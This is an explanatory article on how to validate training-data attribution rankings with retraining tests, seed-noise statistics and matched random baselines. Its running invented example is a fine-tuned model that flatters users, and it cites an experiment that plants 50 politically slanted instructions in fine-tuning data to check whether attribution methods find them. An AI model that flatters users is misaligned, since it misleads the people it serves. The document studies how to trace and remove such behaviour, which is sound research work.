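# Testing a ranking of training examples against random baselines

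## What is being tested when a ranking of training examples is validated?

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which of a model's thousands or billions of training examples are responsible for something it does, such as misreading a digit or flattering its users. Developers want to know this so they can delete mislabelled data, choose what to train on next, or remove an unwanted behaviour at its source. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into the behaviour under study, the unit of training data that may have caused it, and the measure of influence that links the two. The unit can be as small as a token or as large as a web domain, but most of the literature uses individual training examples.

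The output of an attribution method is an estimate that can be wrong, so researchers validate it by changing the training data, retraining the model and checking how the behaviour changes. The result of this test is easy to misread.

### From scores to a ranking

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that fits nearly all of these methods. A method takes a training set and a model output of interest, such as the loss on one test example (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse). It returns a score for each training example, a real number representing that example's importance to the output. Sorting the examples by score gives a ranking.

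A behaviour usually shows up across many prompts, so researchers measure it on a set of examples or prompts, called a query set, and add up each training example's scores over that set. *Daunce* (2025), which introduces an attribution method of that name, uses test questions that a fine-tuned language model answers correctly under three different random seeds. It ranks training examples by their total scores over those questions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does much the same for GPT-2, a small older language model, with 50 blocks of held-out text as the query set. Each ranking is therefore specific to its query set, and a different set could put the same training data in a different order.

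Influence functions are the best-known family of attribution methods. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) took them from robust statistics and applied them to neural networks, to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. Measuring this directly requires a separate training run for each example removed. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate how its parameters would have shifted if the example had counted very slightly more in training. The example's gradient gives the direction of the shift, and the curvature of the training loss gives the distance, because some shifts raise the loss on the rest of the data more than others. The gradient of the query's loss then converts the shift into a predicted change in the output. Removing one example out of *n* changes its weight by −1/*n*,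 so the same quantity, rescaled, estimates the effect of removal.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single minimum of a convex loss. Koh and Liang checked its predictions on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, where that assumption roughly holds. For each of the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, they retrained the model without that point, and the predicted change in loss closely matched the actual change. Large neural networks don't satisfy the assumption, and Park and colleagues found that influence-function estimates were markedly worse at predicting the outcome of retraining them. The derivation alone is therefore not enough reason to trust a ranking of a language model's training data.

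The meaning of a score's sign also varies between sources. Under Koh and Liang's convention, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) restates, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the loss on the query, so the example is harmful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the opposite convention. Anyone who sorts the list in the wrong order will remove the examples that were suppressing the behaviour.

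### Three forms of test

All of these tests use a retrain as the ground truth, meaning one new training run on a changed training set. Its outcome depends on the data and also on a seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the two effects by dividing the variance that comes from the seed by the variance that comes from training on different random subsets of the data. For the median query, the ratio was 0.19 for BERT, a small language model, on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For a small image classifier it was 3.43, so the seed mattered considerably more than the choice of data.

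One check that requires no retraining is to read the top-ranked examples and see whether they look relevant. Park and colleagues consider this a useful sanity check but call it subjective and unreliable. Retraining tests come in three common forms, which support different claims.

One test is to keep the top *k* examples, train on those alone, and measure performance on the target. Success supports the claim that the chosen examples are enough to produce the outcome. Deng and colleagues point out a limitation of this test for large language models. Hardly anyone can afford to pretrain from scratch on each selection, so most studies fine-tune an existing model or continue its training for a while, and a gain under light training may not carry over to a full run.

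Another test is to remove the top *k* examples and retrain on the rest. If the behaviour weakens by more than it otherwise would, it depended on those examples. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) runs this test one query at a time. It selects 100 test examples that the model classifies correctly under all of five seeds, removes the top *k* training examples for each, retrains with three seeds, and reports the fraction of test examples that the new models misclassify. *Daunce* needs fewer retrains because it removes examples by their summed scores, so one set of retrains covers every query. A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If 5,000 examples all teach the same behaviour, removing the top 1,000 may change little, even though they did shape the original model.

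The remaining form tests the scores on random subsets of the training data instead of the top-ranked examples. Researchers draw many such subsets, retrain the model on each, and record its output. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset to get a predicted output. The rank correlation between predicted and observed outputs is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. A high LDS supports the claim that the scores predict the effect of arbitrary changes to the training set.

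That claim is broad, but the test doesn't show what happens when all the top-ranked examples are removed at once. In the GPT-2 experiment, the test used 100 subsets, each with half of the training blocks, and a random half nearly always contains about half of the top-ranked examples. The predictions also rest on the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, which Deng and colleagues note can fail when a lot of data is removed. These are good reasons to run both tests, as the GPT-2 experiment does. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), a study of image generators, also cites limitations of the LDS and adds a removal test, which removes the top 1,000 training images for one set of retrained models and 1,000 random images for the control.

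### When does a fall from 20% to 15% count as evidence?

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 examples, and the model flatters the user on 20% of test prompts. An attribution method ranks the examples by their estimated contribution to the flattery. The developer removes the top 1,000, retrains once on the other 9,000, and measures a flattery rate of 15%. The developer then has to judge whether the ranking is any good.

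The developer can't tell yet, because they don't know what removing 1,000 random examples would do. A model fine-tuned on a tenth less data may show slightly less of everything it learned from fine-tuning, including flattery. If random removals bring the rate down to 16% on average, the ranking accounts for only one point of the five-point drop. Random removals could also have no effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which removing random samples barely changed the test loss. But that result covers one model and one measure, so the developer still needs to check the effect on flattery in this model.

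The developer also doesn't know how much repeated runs differ. The 20% came from one training run and the 15% from another. Suppose that five retrains on the full 10,000 examples, with only the seed changed, gave rates between 14% and 23%. A five-point drop would then be unremarkable even if no data had been removed. Some of this spread comes from measuring each model on only 200 prompts, where the difference between 20% and 15% is ten answers. Sampling more responses reduces that part of the spread. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which traces harmful responses to preference data, draws 100 responses to each of 120 prompts. But extra responses only make the estimate of one model's rate more precise, and retraining with another seed will still give a different model.

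A standard statistical test can handle both unknowns together. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the ranking carries no information about flattery, so its top 1,000 examples are no better than a random 1,000. The developer can simulate this by removing 1,000 random examples, retraining with a fresh seed, recording the rate, and repeating. The recorded rates approximate the null distribution, which is the spread of results expected from an uninformative ranking. Because each repeat uses a new random set of examples and a new seed, the spread includes both the effect of losing data and the variation between runs.

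The p-value is the share of random removals that do at least as well as the ranking did. If 30 out of 100 random removals end at 15% or lower, the p-value is about 0.3, and the ranking's result is unremarkable. If only one does, the p-value is about 0.01, and random removal would rarely do this well. The p-value describes how often a worthless ranking would match this result, not the probability that the ranking is worthless, which also depends on how plausible the method was beforehand.

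If the developer decides in advance to accept any p-value of 0.05 or less, about one worthless ranking in twenty will pass by chance. It is at least as easy to reject a useful ranking by mistake. When results vary a lot between retrains, a ranking that truly lowers the rate by three points can look just like a random one, so a failed test with few retrains is weak evidence that the ranking is bad.

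### Accurate, useful, or better than the rivals

If the ranking passes, the developer has learned that it does better than a random ranking on this query set and for this kind of removal. The developer would need separate evidence to show that the scores are accurate, that the ranking is useful for deciding what to do with the data, or that the method is better than other methods. I expect most confusion about validation comes from treating one of these claims as another.

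Accuracy is agreement between predicted and observed effects, for unremarkable examples as well as for the top of the list. *LoRIF* (2026) tests accuracy and usefulness in separate experiments. In the accuracy experiment, the researchers pick 50 training sequences at random before computing any scores, remove them one at a time from a set of 1,024, and correlate the measured effects with the predicted ones across 487 queries. In the usefulness experiment, they use the ranking to select groups of examples from the full corpus and remove each group together. A method could do well in only one of the experiments. Its scores might be far off in size but still put the right examples first, or they might be roughly right everywhere but miss the few examples that matter most.

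Whether a ranking is useful depends on what the developer plans to do with it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that removing, reweighting and replacing a document are separate questions, and that an estimate for one action does not justify another. They cite a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to trace toxic output in a small language model. Dropping the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of them cut it by 33%, but made the model's predictions of ordinary text 21% worse. When Coalson and colleagues instead used refined scores for individual tokens to suppress toxic patterns during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The influence estimates therefore contained usable information, but ranking whole documents was a poor way to choose what to delete. Rosser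 and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also report that deletion had very little effect on most of the broad behaviours they targeted.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares four treatments of the same 1,600 examples, selected from 64,000: deleting them, doubling their weight in training, rewriting their responses as refusals, and rewriting their responses as compliant answers. Because the ranking chose the same examples each time, any difference between the resulting models comes from the treatment.

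Showing that one method is better than its rivals requires putting them all through the same test, and the winner can depend on a single property of the dataset. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned language models on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one, and counted how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC, an influence-function method, recovered 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%. BM25, a keyword-search formula that uses no gradients, did well throughout, though it trails influence functions on some other benchmarks.

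Beating a rival method and beating random selection are separate results too. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) removed the 1,000 training images ranked highest by each of two methods, retrained the model, and measured how far its pictures moved from the originals. On one small image dataset, the median distance was 8.97 for the paper's own method, D-TRAK, and 5.90 for TRAK. The experiment also includes a control with 1,000 random removals, which is needed to tell how much of that movement any retraining would have caused. Methods should also be compared on price. For the 378,341 preference pairs in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a ranking cost about $30 with the paper's own probe, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with a language model as judge. A gradient method that beats random selection but only ties with the probe is still the worse choice, because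 it costs roughly ten times as much.

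## Can the effect of a single training example be told apart from training noise?

Suppose the developer with the flattering model removes only the top-ranked example, retrains, and sees the flattery rate fall from 20% to 18%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a different pair of seeds would give a different gap. The 2-point drop is therefore one sample from the distribution of effects that removing the example can have across seeds.

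The null hypothesis for a single score is that training with the example and training without it produce the same distribution of outcomes. Rejecting it requires retraining many times with the example and many times without it, because removing one example out of thousands usually changes the outcome much less than changing the random seed does.

### A t-test for one example

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) introduced the first formal test of this kind. Karthikeyan and Søgaard had already recommended averaging attribution scores over several training runs. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the average isn't enough, because judging an average effect requires knowing how much the effect varies.

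Their test takes one training image and one test image, and works as follows:

1. Train ten models on the full training set and keep the last five checkpoints of each, which gives 50 models. Do the same with the training image left out.
2. Measure each model's loss on the test image. Subtract the loss of every model that had the training image from the loss of every model that didn't, which gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 differences.
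3. Compute the mean of these differences and their sample standard deviation, *s*.
4. Divide the mean by *s*/√2,500 to get a t-statistic, and convert that to a p-value. A high p-value means that noise dominates the effect.

The null hypothesis is that the mean effect is zero. This is a weaker claim than saying the two distributions are the same, because removing an example could change the spread of outcomes without changing the mean.

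Nguyen and colleagues ran the test on every pair in two small image datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When the ten runs differed in their starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the runs differed only in how they shuffled the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. These averages don't show what share of pairs noise dominates. The researchers describe pairs with a clear effect as rare, though they found some in most of their experiments.

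I would not read these p-values as exact error rates. If no training image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, but the average here is 0.692. One likely reason is that the models with and without the image started from the same ten sets of parameters, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. Step 2 ignores this and pairs every model with every other, which overstates the noise in the mean. Step 4 understates the noise by treating 2,500 differences as independent when they come from only 20 training runs. The comparisons between settings are still informative, and they are discouraging for work with larger models. When only the shuffling varied, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

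The paper also found that a stable score can be wrong. Grad-Cos, which scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's, had an average p-value of 0.003 in a setting where the true effects averaged 0.331. Its scores were nearly the same in every run, although the true effects varied a lot. In the same setting, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the true average effects. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods only on pairs with low noise. This is sensible for researchers, but finding those pairs takes the same compute-heavy retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid.

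### How easily can the two distributions be told apart?

Later work compares whole distributions instead of their means. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example. Removing training example A always raises accuracy by 0.1%. Removing example B raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The mean effect is 0.1% in both cases, but no ranking by a single number suits every developer. A developer who will retrain only once should remove A, because removing B will probably achieve nothing. If the developer can train 20 models and keep the best, removing B is better, because the chance that at least one of the 20 gets the larger gain is about 88%.

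f-INE defines influence through a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to train with or without the example, and an observer who sees only the outcome, such as the loss on a query, has to guess which it was. The observer can make two kinds of error: guessing "without" when the example was there (with probability α), or guessing "with" when it wasn't (with probability β). Making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. The curve of the lowest possible β for each α, called the trade-off curve, describes how well anyone can distinguish the two distributions. The idea comes from research on privacy, where the worry is that an outsider could work out whether a person's record was in the training data.

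Ranking examples by whole curves is impractical because two curves can cross. Panda and colleagues therefore summarise each curve by one number, μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that would be equally hard to tell apart. The formula is μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. At μ = 1, an observer who allows a 5% rate for the first error makes the second 74% of the time. At μ = 3, that falls to about 9%. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

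A theorem resembling the central limit theorem justifies using one number, μ. It shows that the trade-off curve approaches the bell-curve form when training consists of many nearly identical steps. As Examples A and B show, μ can't accurately represent an effect that appears in one run out of ten, because such an effect doesn't look like a shifted bell curve.

Estimating μ directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times with and without the example. The f-INE algorithm uses one training run instead. At each of many checkpoints, it measures how well the query's gradient matches the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. It uses these two sets of similarities in place of the two distributions of retrained outcomes. It then computes μ at every threshold for separating the two sets and keeps the value with the largest magnitude.

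That makes f-INE a new attribution method more than a test of one. Its measurements all come from a single run, so they don't directly measure how much outcomes vary between runs. Taking the largest μ over all thresholds also pushes scores away from zero, because two finite samples from the same distribution will differ somewhere. A developer would need to know what scores the algorithm gives to irrelevant examples before treating a score as evidence against the null hypothesis.

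The method does give steadier rankings. Panda and colleagues measured the overlap between the examples that each method selected under different seeds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. f-INE scored 0.938, compared with 0.736 for TRAK and 0.567 for influence functions. After Grad-Cos, stability alone isn't very reassuring, but they also found some evidence that f-INE is accurate. They added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model. The top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages the same kind of gradient similarity. The top 20% of a random ranking would contain about 20% of them.

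### Predicting how the distribution moves

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of models determined by the training set. In this framework, an attribution method should predict how the distribution of outputs changes when an example is removed from the training set. The change can be measured as a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

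These measures can give different answers about which example matters most. In a toy problem that fits a curve to a few dozen points, removing point 30 moved the average prediction the most. Removing point 31 moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Nguyen's t-test would rank point 30 higher. In experiments on larger datasets, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data twice, once by measured effect on the mean and once by measured effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members on one dataset and 11% on the other, about what two unrelated rankings would share.

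To predict the new distribution, the researchers train many models on the full data and shift each model's output by the estimated effect of the removal. They estimate that effect with unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in one example's weight through every step of training. They also prove that, over long training runs, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence-function formula, apart from a component that barely affected the outputs in their tests. The proof doesn't require the convex loss that Koh and Liang assumed. This suggests influence functions can describe how a population of models shifts even when they fail to predict the result of a particular run.

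A data-cleaning experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained ten image classifiers with different seeds and used influence functions to choose 5,000 harmful training images to remove. In one condition, they chose a separate set for each seed using only that seed's model, then retrained with the same seed. In the other, they chose one set for all ten seeds using the average scores. If influence functions were accurate for individual runs, the separate sets should have done at least as well as the shared set, but the shared set improved accuracy more on average.

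The framework may also explain why several earlier studies found almost no correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining without one example. Those studies treated the finding as evidence against the scores, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They removed four training examples, one at a time, from the data for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and trained 500 models for each case. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero across individual models, but approached 90% when they compared averages over hundreds of seeds. Four removals and one query are weak support for a general claim, but the result shows that a near-zero correlation from a few retrains is little evidence against the scores.

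### Why paired seeds need fewer retrains

Training with hundreds of seeds per example is rarely practical except for tiny networks. The number of seeds needed depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. With *k* independent retrains with the example and *k* without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*k*), where σ is the standard deviation of outcomes between seeds. If removing the example changes the mean by δ, then δ is twice the standard error, roughly the conventional threshold for significance, when *k* = 8σ²/δ². An effect a tenth as large as the noise therefore requires 800 retrains with the example and 800 without.

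Pairing the seeds can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. The two runs in a pair start from the same parameters and see the same examples in the same order, except for the one removed. If the starting parameters produce an unusually high loss, they will tend to do so in both runs, and the subtraction cancels it. With a correlation of ρ between the paired outcomes, the requirement falls to *k* = 8(1 − ρ)σ²/δ², so a correlation of 0.9 cuts 800 pairs to 80. The average effect stays the same. The test has to use the 80 differences within pairs to benefit from this, instead of comparing every model with every other.

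However, the correlation is fragile. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that deleting one example can change the step at which every later example appears, and that small differences can lead two training runs to produce quite different models. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the first problem by leaving the example in its batch with its weight set to zero.

The accuracy experiment in *LoRIF* is a careful use of paired seeds on a language model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained GPT-2 51 times, once on the full set and once without each of 50 preselected sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters, data order and batches. Removing a sequence left its batch with seven members instead of eight, so no other sequence moved. The researchers also used deterministic computation and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts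 of the network during training.

They averaged both the measured effects and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds. For each query, they then computed the rank correlation between the two averages across the 50 removed sequences. The mean correlation over the 487 queries was 0.3966 (95% interval 0.3847 to 0.4082) for LoRIF and 0.3648 (0.3529 to 0.3767) for LoGRA, an earlier method that also works with compressed gradients.

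Worthless scores would have an average correlation of about zero, so both methods detect the effects of single sequences. The gap between the methods is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest, because the researchers resampled only the queries. The intervals show how the averages might change with other queries, but not with another 50 sequences or another 50 seeds. The correlations also describe scores averaged over 50 trained models, and a developer with one model may get a worse ranking. Some noise remains in the measured effects even after 50 seeds, and it lowers the correlation of any method, however accurate.

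Pairing is also useful to someone who has a finished model but can't repeat its training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without the example, with the same random choices in both runs. The difference in output is then averaged over many sets of random choices. Both runs start from the released parameters, so initialisation adds no noise. But this measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which may differ from how much the example contributed when the model was first trained.

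### Why most tests use groups

Even with pairing, detecting the effect of one example takes an impractical number of retrains when the training set is large, because the effect shrinks as the dataset grows and much of the seed noise remains. If the 1,000 removed examples caused all of the five-point drop in the developer's original test, each contributed 0.005 points on average. If the flattery rate has a standard deviation of four points between seeds, detecting an effect that small would take about five million retrains on each side. Paired seeds with a correlation of 0.99 would reduce that to about 50,000 pairs. Detecting the effect of the whole group would take about five retrains on each side, even without pairing.

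Testing a group takes far fewer retrains because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. This reduction depends on the examples in the group having effects of the same sign, as those at the top of a good ranking should. In a random group, positive and negative effects partly cancel. The LDS compensates by changing a large part of the training set at once, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret it as a test of how well a method ranks subsets by their mean effect.

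Testing examples in groups reveals less about each one. If 100 of the developer's top 1,000 examples caused the whole drop, the ranking could pass the test even if the other 900 were irrelevant.

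## What should a random baseline hold fixed?

If removing the developer's top 1,000 examples lowers the flattery rate more than removing 1,000 random ones, the ranking may have found the examples that teach flattery. The drop may also be larger because those examples are the longest in the dataset, come mostly from one forum, or include every copy of a few duplicated texts. The random baseline is the outcome when the developer keeps or removes the same amount of data at random under stated constraints, and each added constraint excludes another explanation for the ranking's success.

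### Why an untouched model is the wrong comparison

The loosest comparison is with a model trained on the unchanged data. The null hypothesis is then that the removal has no effect on the outcome, and removing any 1,000 examples might be enough to reject it.

Removing training examples at random changes a model in several ways. Deleting a random half of a dataset deletes about half of its bad examples, which may be enough to make the model less misaligned. Deletion also shortens training. At ten examples per step, cutting a dataset from 10,000 examples to 9,000 reduces one pass from 1,000 steps to 900, so the model has less time to move away from its starting point. Removal can also change the mix of data. Taking web text out of a corpus, for example, raises the share of everything else, including arithmetic.

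In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) keep the length of training fixed by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They return to an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open language model, swap the documents that match certain test questions for unrelated ones, and train to the next checkpoint with everything else in its original order. They also repeat the run on the original data several times, because identical runs gave different results. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs. In their experiment on simple facts, accuracy barely changed on the questions they hadn't targeted, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop on the targeted ones. Swapping out an equal number of random documents would test more directly whether the choice of documents mattered.

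Comparing with an untouched model is just as misleading when the developer keeps the top-ranked examples. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a mid-sized language model on 10,000 worked solutions to maths problems, selected from a pool of 93,000. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 6.18 to 56.98 with solutions selected by LESS, the gradient-similarity method. It rose to 55.03 with randomly selected solutions, which is 96% of the improvement achieved with LESS.

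### Random subsets of equal size

The usual baseline, also used in the original flattery test, is a uniform draw in which every set of *k* examples is equally likely. The null hypothesis is that the top *k* are no better than a random *k*. If the ranking beats this baseline, the general effects of losing *k* examples, including the shorter training run, can't explain the difference. But the ranking might still have done better only because it places long examples near the top.

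A simple way to run this baseline is to treat random scores as one more attribution method. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* for feature attribution, which scores the pixels of an input image instead of the training examples. Their "pseudo-method" gave every pixel a random number between 0 and 1. They compared it with 14 real methods on 256 images from each of eight datasets, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods image by image without assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Most real methods beat the random scores on nearly every metric for the smallest images, but for larger images, which methods did well depended more on the metric.

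A dummy method is useful because it goes through the same pipeline as the real ones. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, that additions such as sampling for diversity can obscure what the attribution method contributed. If the developer removes near-duplicates from the ranking's selection, they need to do the same for the random selection, or the ranking will get credit for any improvement that came from removing them.

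Gevaert and colleagues generated only one random map per image, but they could average out the chance variation across 256 images. A removal test usually produces one outcome per ranking for the whole query set, so the developer needs many random rankings.

### Equal numbers of tokens

Two subsets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection* (2019) found that one selection method produced translation systems twice as large as those from competing methods, because it chose much longer sentences. Popular filters for web text can shift the length in either direction. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), random documents average about 3,500 characters, compared with 2,500 for documents selected by the DCLM filter and 5,100 for those selected by FineWeb-Edu.

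The same problem affects the comparison between LESS and random selection. LESS won by 1.95 points, but its maths solutions contained 70.6 million tokens, 17% more than the 60.3 million in the 10,000 random solutions. The uniform baseline can't show how much of the gain came from the extra text. When Lee and colleagues simply took the longest solutions, with 142.3 million tokens, they beat random selection by 3.70 points. Selecting shorter solutions can also lower a method's score. RSR, which selects solutions using the model's own token predictions, scored 3.79 points below random, but its selection had only 34.9 million tokens.

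A token-matched baseline draws random examples until they contain as many tokens as the ranking's selection. The null hypothesis is that the selection is no better than the same amount of random text. *TRIM* (2026) matches token counts by capping every condition at 800,000 tokens. It compares three ways of choosing instructions for fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters: selecting at random, removing near-duplicates, and removing near-duplicates and then selecting for diversity. Neither filter improved on random selection, which had slightly lower perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) on held-out text. The differences were less than 0.2%.

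That evidence is modest, and *TRIM* presents it that way. It covers one small model, and the filters are not attribution rankings. *TRIM* also says that larger budgets, stronger quality signals or runs with several seeds could change the result.

When a method selects individual tokens instead of whole examples, the baseline may need to match how the tokens are arranged as well as how many there are. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) uses one baseline that keeps scattered random tokens and another that keeps unbroken random spans of the response. If a method beats only the scattered tokens, the reason might just be that continuous text is better to learn from.

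### A ranking that only finds long examples

An invented version of the flattery experiment shows how length can produce a false success. Suppose the developer's 10,000 examples consist of 2,000 long ones with 900 tokens each and 8,000 short ones with 100 tokens each. Flattery is spread evenly through the text, so removing any 130,000 tokens lowers the flattery rate by one point. The ranking knows nothing about flattery except that it favours long examples, and its top 1,000 contains 700 long and 300 short ones. Averaged over many retrains, the results are:

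| Examples removed | Long | Short | Tokens removed | Flattery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1,000 at random | 200 | 800 | 260,000 | 18% |
| Random, matched on tokens | about 510 | about 2,030 | 660,000 | 15% |
| 1,000 at random, matched on length | 700 | 300 | 660,000 | 15% |
| Top 1,000 of the ranking | 700 | 300 | 660,000 | 15% |

The ranking beats uniform random selection by three points, but it has no advantage over a random set of 700 long examples and 300 short ones. If the rate varies by about one point between random draws, the comparison with uniform selection would look convincing on its own.

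The token-matched baseline also gives 15%, but only by removing about 2,540 examples. Matching on length holds both the number of examples and the number of tokens fixed. This matters in real data because long examples differ from short ones in more than the amount of text. When Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on programming problems, the longest solutions contained 70.7 million tokens and the random ones 39.1 million, yet training on the longest gave lower scores on both benchmarks (16.3 against 19.4, and 13.7 against 15.5). A developer can't correct for length by assuming that more text is always better.

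Attribution rankings can be as strongly skewed by length as in the example. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. The preferred response was shorter in 40.3% of all pairs and in 39.9% of a random tenth. It was shorter in 80.6% of the top tenth chosen by TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, compared with 57.2% for influence functions and 45.3% for TRAK. These figures don't show that length affected the trained models. But comparing lengths requires no retraining, so a developer can do it before deciding what the random baseline should match.

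### Matching on length, source, label and duplicates

To build a matched baseline, the developer divides the training data into groups, for example by source and length band. They count how many of the top *k* examples fall into each group, then draw the same number at random from that group. Statisticians call this stratification. The null hypothesis is that the ranking is no better than chance at choosing examples within a group. If the ranking beats this baseline, the number of examples from each group cannot alone explain the result.

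A random baseline can also hold labels fixed. Suppose a ranking for a misclassified cat picture puts 1,000 cats at the top. A uniform draw of 1,000 images from ten equally sized classes would include only about 100 cats, so a method that just listed cats first could beat it. Comparing the top 1,000 with 1,000 randomly drawn cats shows whether it matters which cats are ranked highest.

Copies of a text receive nearly the same score, so removing examples by rank tends to remove all the copies together. If a text has ten copies, a random draw of a tenth of the data would remove all ten about once in ten billion attempts. The developer should therefore group copies into clusters and draw whole clusters at random.

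*Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026), by Jia, Zhou and colleagues, gives a good example of a matched baseline. The researchers continued training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to help it handle long texts. The control was a random draw from the same pool as the ranked documents, all of which had at least 128,000 tokens. The successful ranking scores a document by the share of its tokens that become much easier to predict when a model can see far back in the text. The ranking has no query set, so it isn't an attribution method in the usual sense, but the same control would work equally well for one.

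In a 10-billion-token mixture of short and long documents, the long documents selected by the ranking beat random long documents by 4.59 points on HELMET and 3.33 on RULER, two benchmarks of how well models use long texts. Across three training seeds, no condition had a standard deviation above 0.27 on HELMET or 0.16 on RULER, but results may vary more with a different random draw of documents. The margins were almost the same, at 4.54 and 3.28 points, when the researchers trained on 6 billion tokens without mixing in short documents. I give the RULER result more weight because the researchers had used HELMET to choose the ranking's cut-off.

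Length can't explain these margins, and the mix of sources probably can't either. Jia and colleagues resampled the selected documents to restore the original proportions of broad categories such as books, web pages and papers. This changed the HELMET score by at most 0.3 points and the RULER score by at most 0.2.

Matching removes only the differences that the developer thought to measure. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that methods that select worked solutions by their likelihood under a model tend to pick those with longer steps. Two solutions of the same total length can have steps of very different lengths, so matching on total length might not remove this bias.

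A developer can also apply the constraint by changing the candidate pool. Jiao and colleagues test whether attribution methods can find the unsafe examples when fewer than 100 are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. In the harder version, the harmless data includes safe responses, such as refusals, to similar toxic prompts. The methods did substantially worse on this version, which suggests they had relied partly on style or subject.

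### Shuffling scores within groups

The developer can shuffle the attribution method's scores among the examples in each group instead of drawing new subsets. The null hypothesis is that, within a group, it makes no difference which example has which score. For a single top-*k* test, shuffling is equivalent to the matched draw, because each group keeps the same number of top-*k* scores.

Shuffling is more useful when the test depends on the scores themselves, for instance if the developer uses them to weight examples in training. Random numbers between 0 and 1 might produce a very different spread of weights, which could itself affect the outcome, whereas shuffled scores keep the original spread. Shuffled scores also suit tests at several cut-offs, because the top 500 of a shuffled ranking is still part of its top 1,000. If the ranking then passes the test, neither group membership nor the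 spread of the scores explains the result, but differences between examples within the same group still could.

Making the groups narrower reduces those differences but leaves fewer examples to draw from. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of how language models represent reasoning and memorised facts, paired prompts of nearly identical length and ended up with only 20 usable examples. Small groups also cause a problem for removal tests. If a group has 1,000 members and the ranking selects 900, a matched random draw will share about 810 of them. It would be hard for even a perfect ranking to beat a baseline that removes mostly the same data.

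### When matching goes too far

A ranking can fail against a matched baseline because the matched property is what made the ranking useful. Suppose all the flattering examples came from one forum and the ranking put that forum's posts at the top. A source-matched baseline would remove random posts from the same forum and might reduce flattery just as much, in which case the ranking would fail the test even though it had found the cause.

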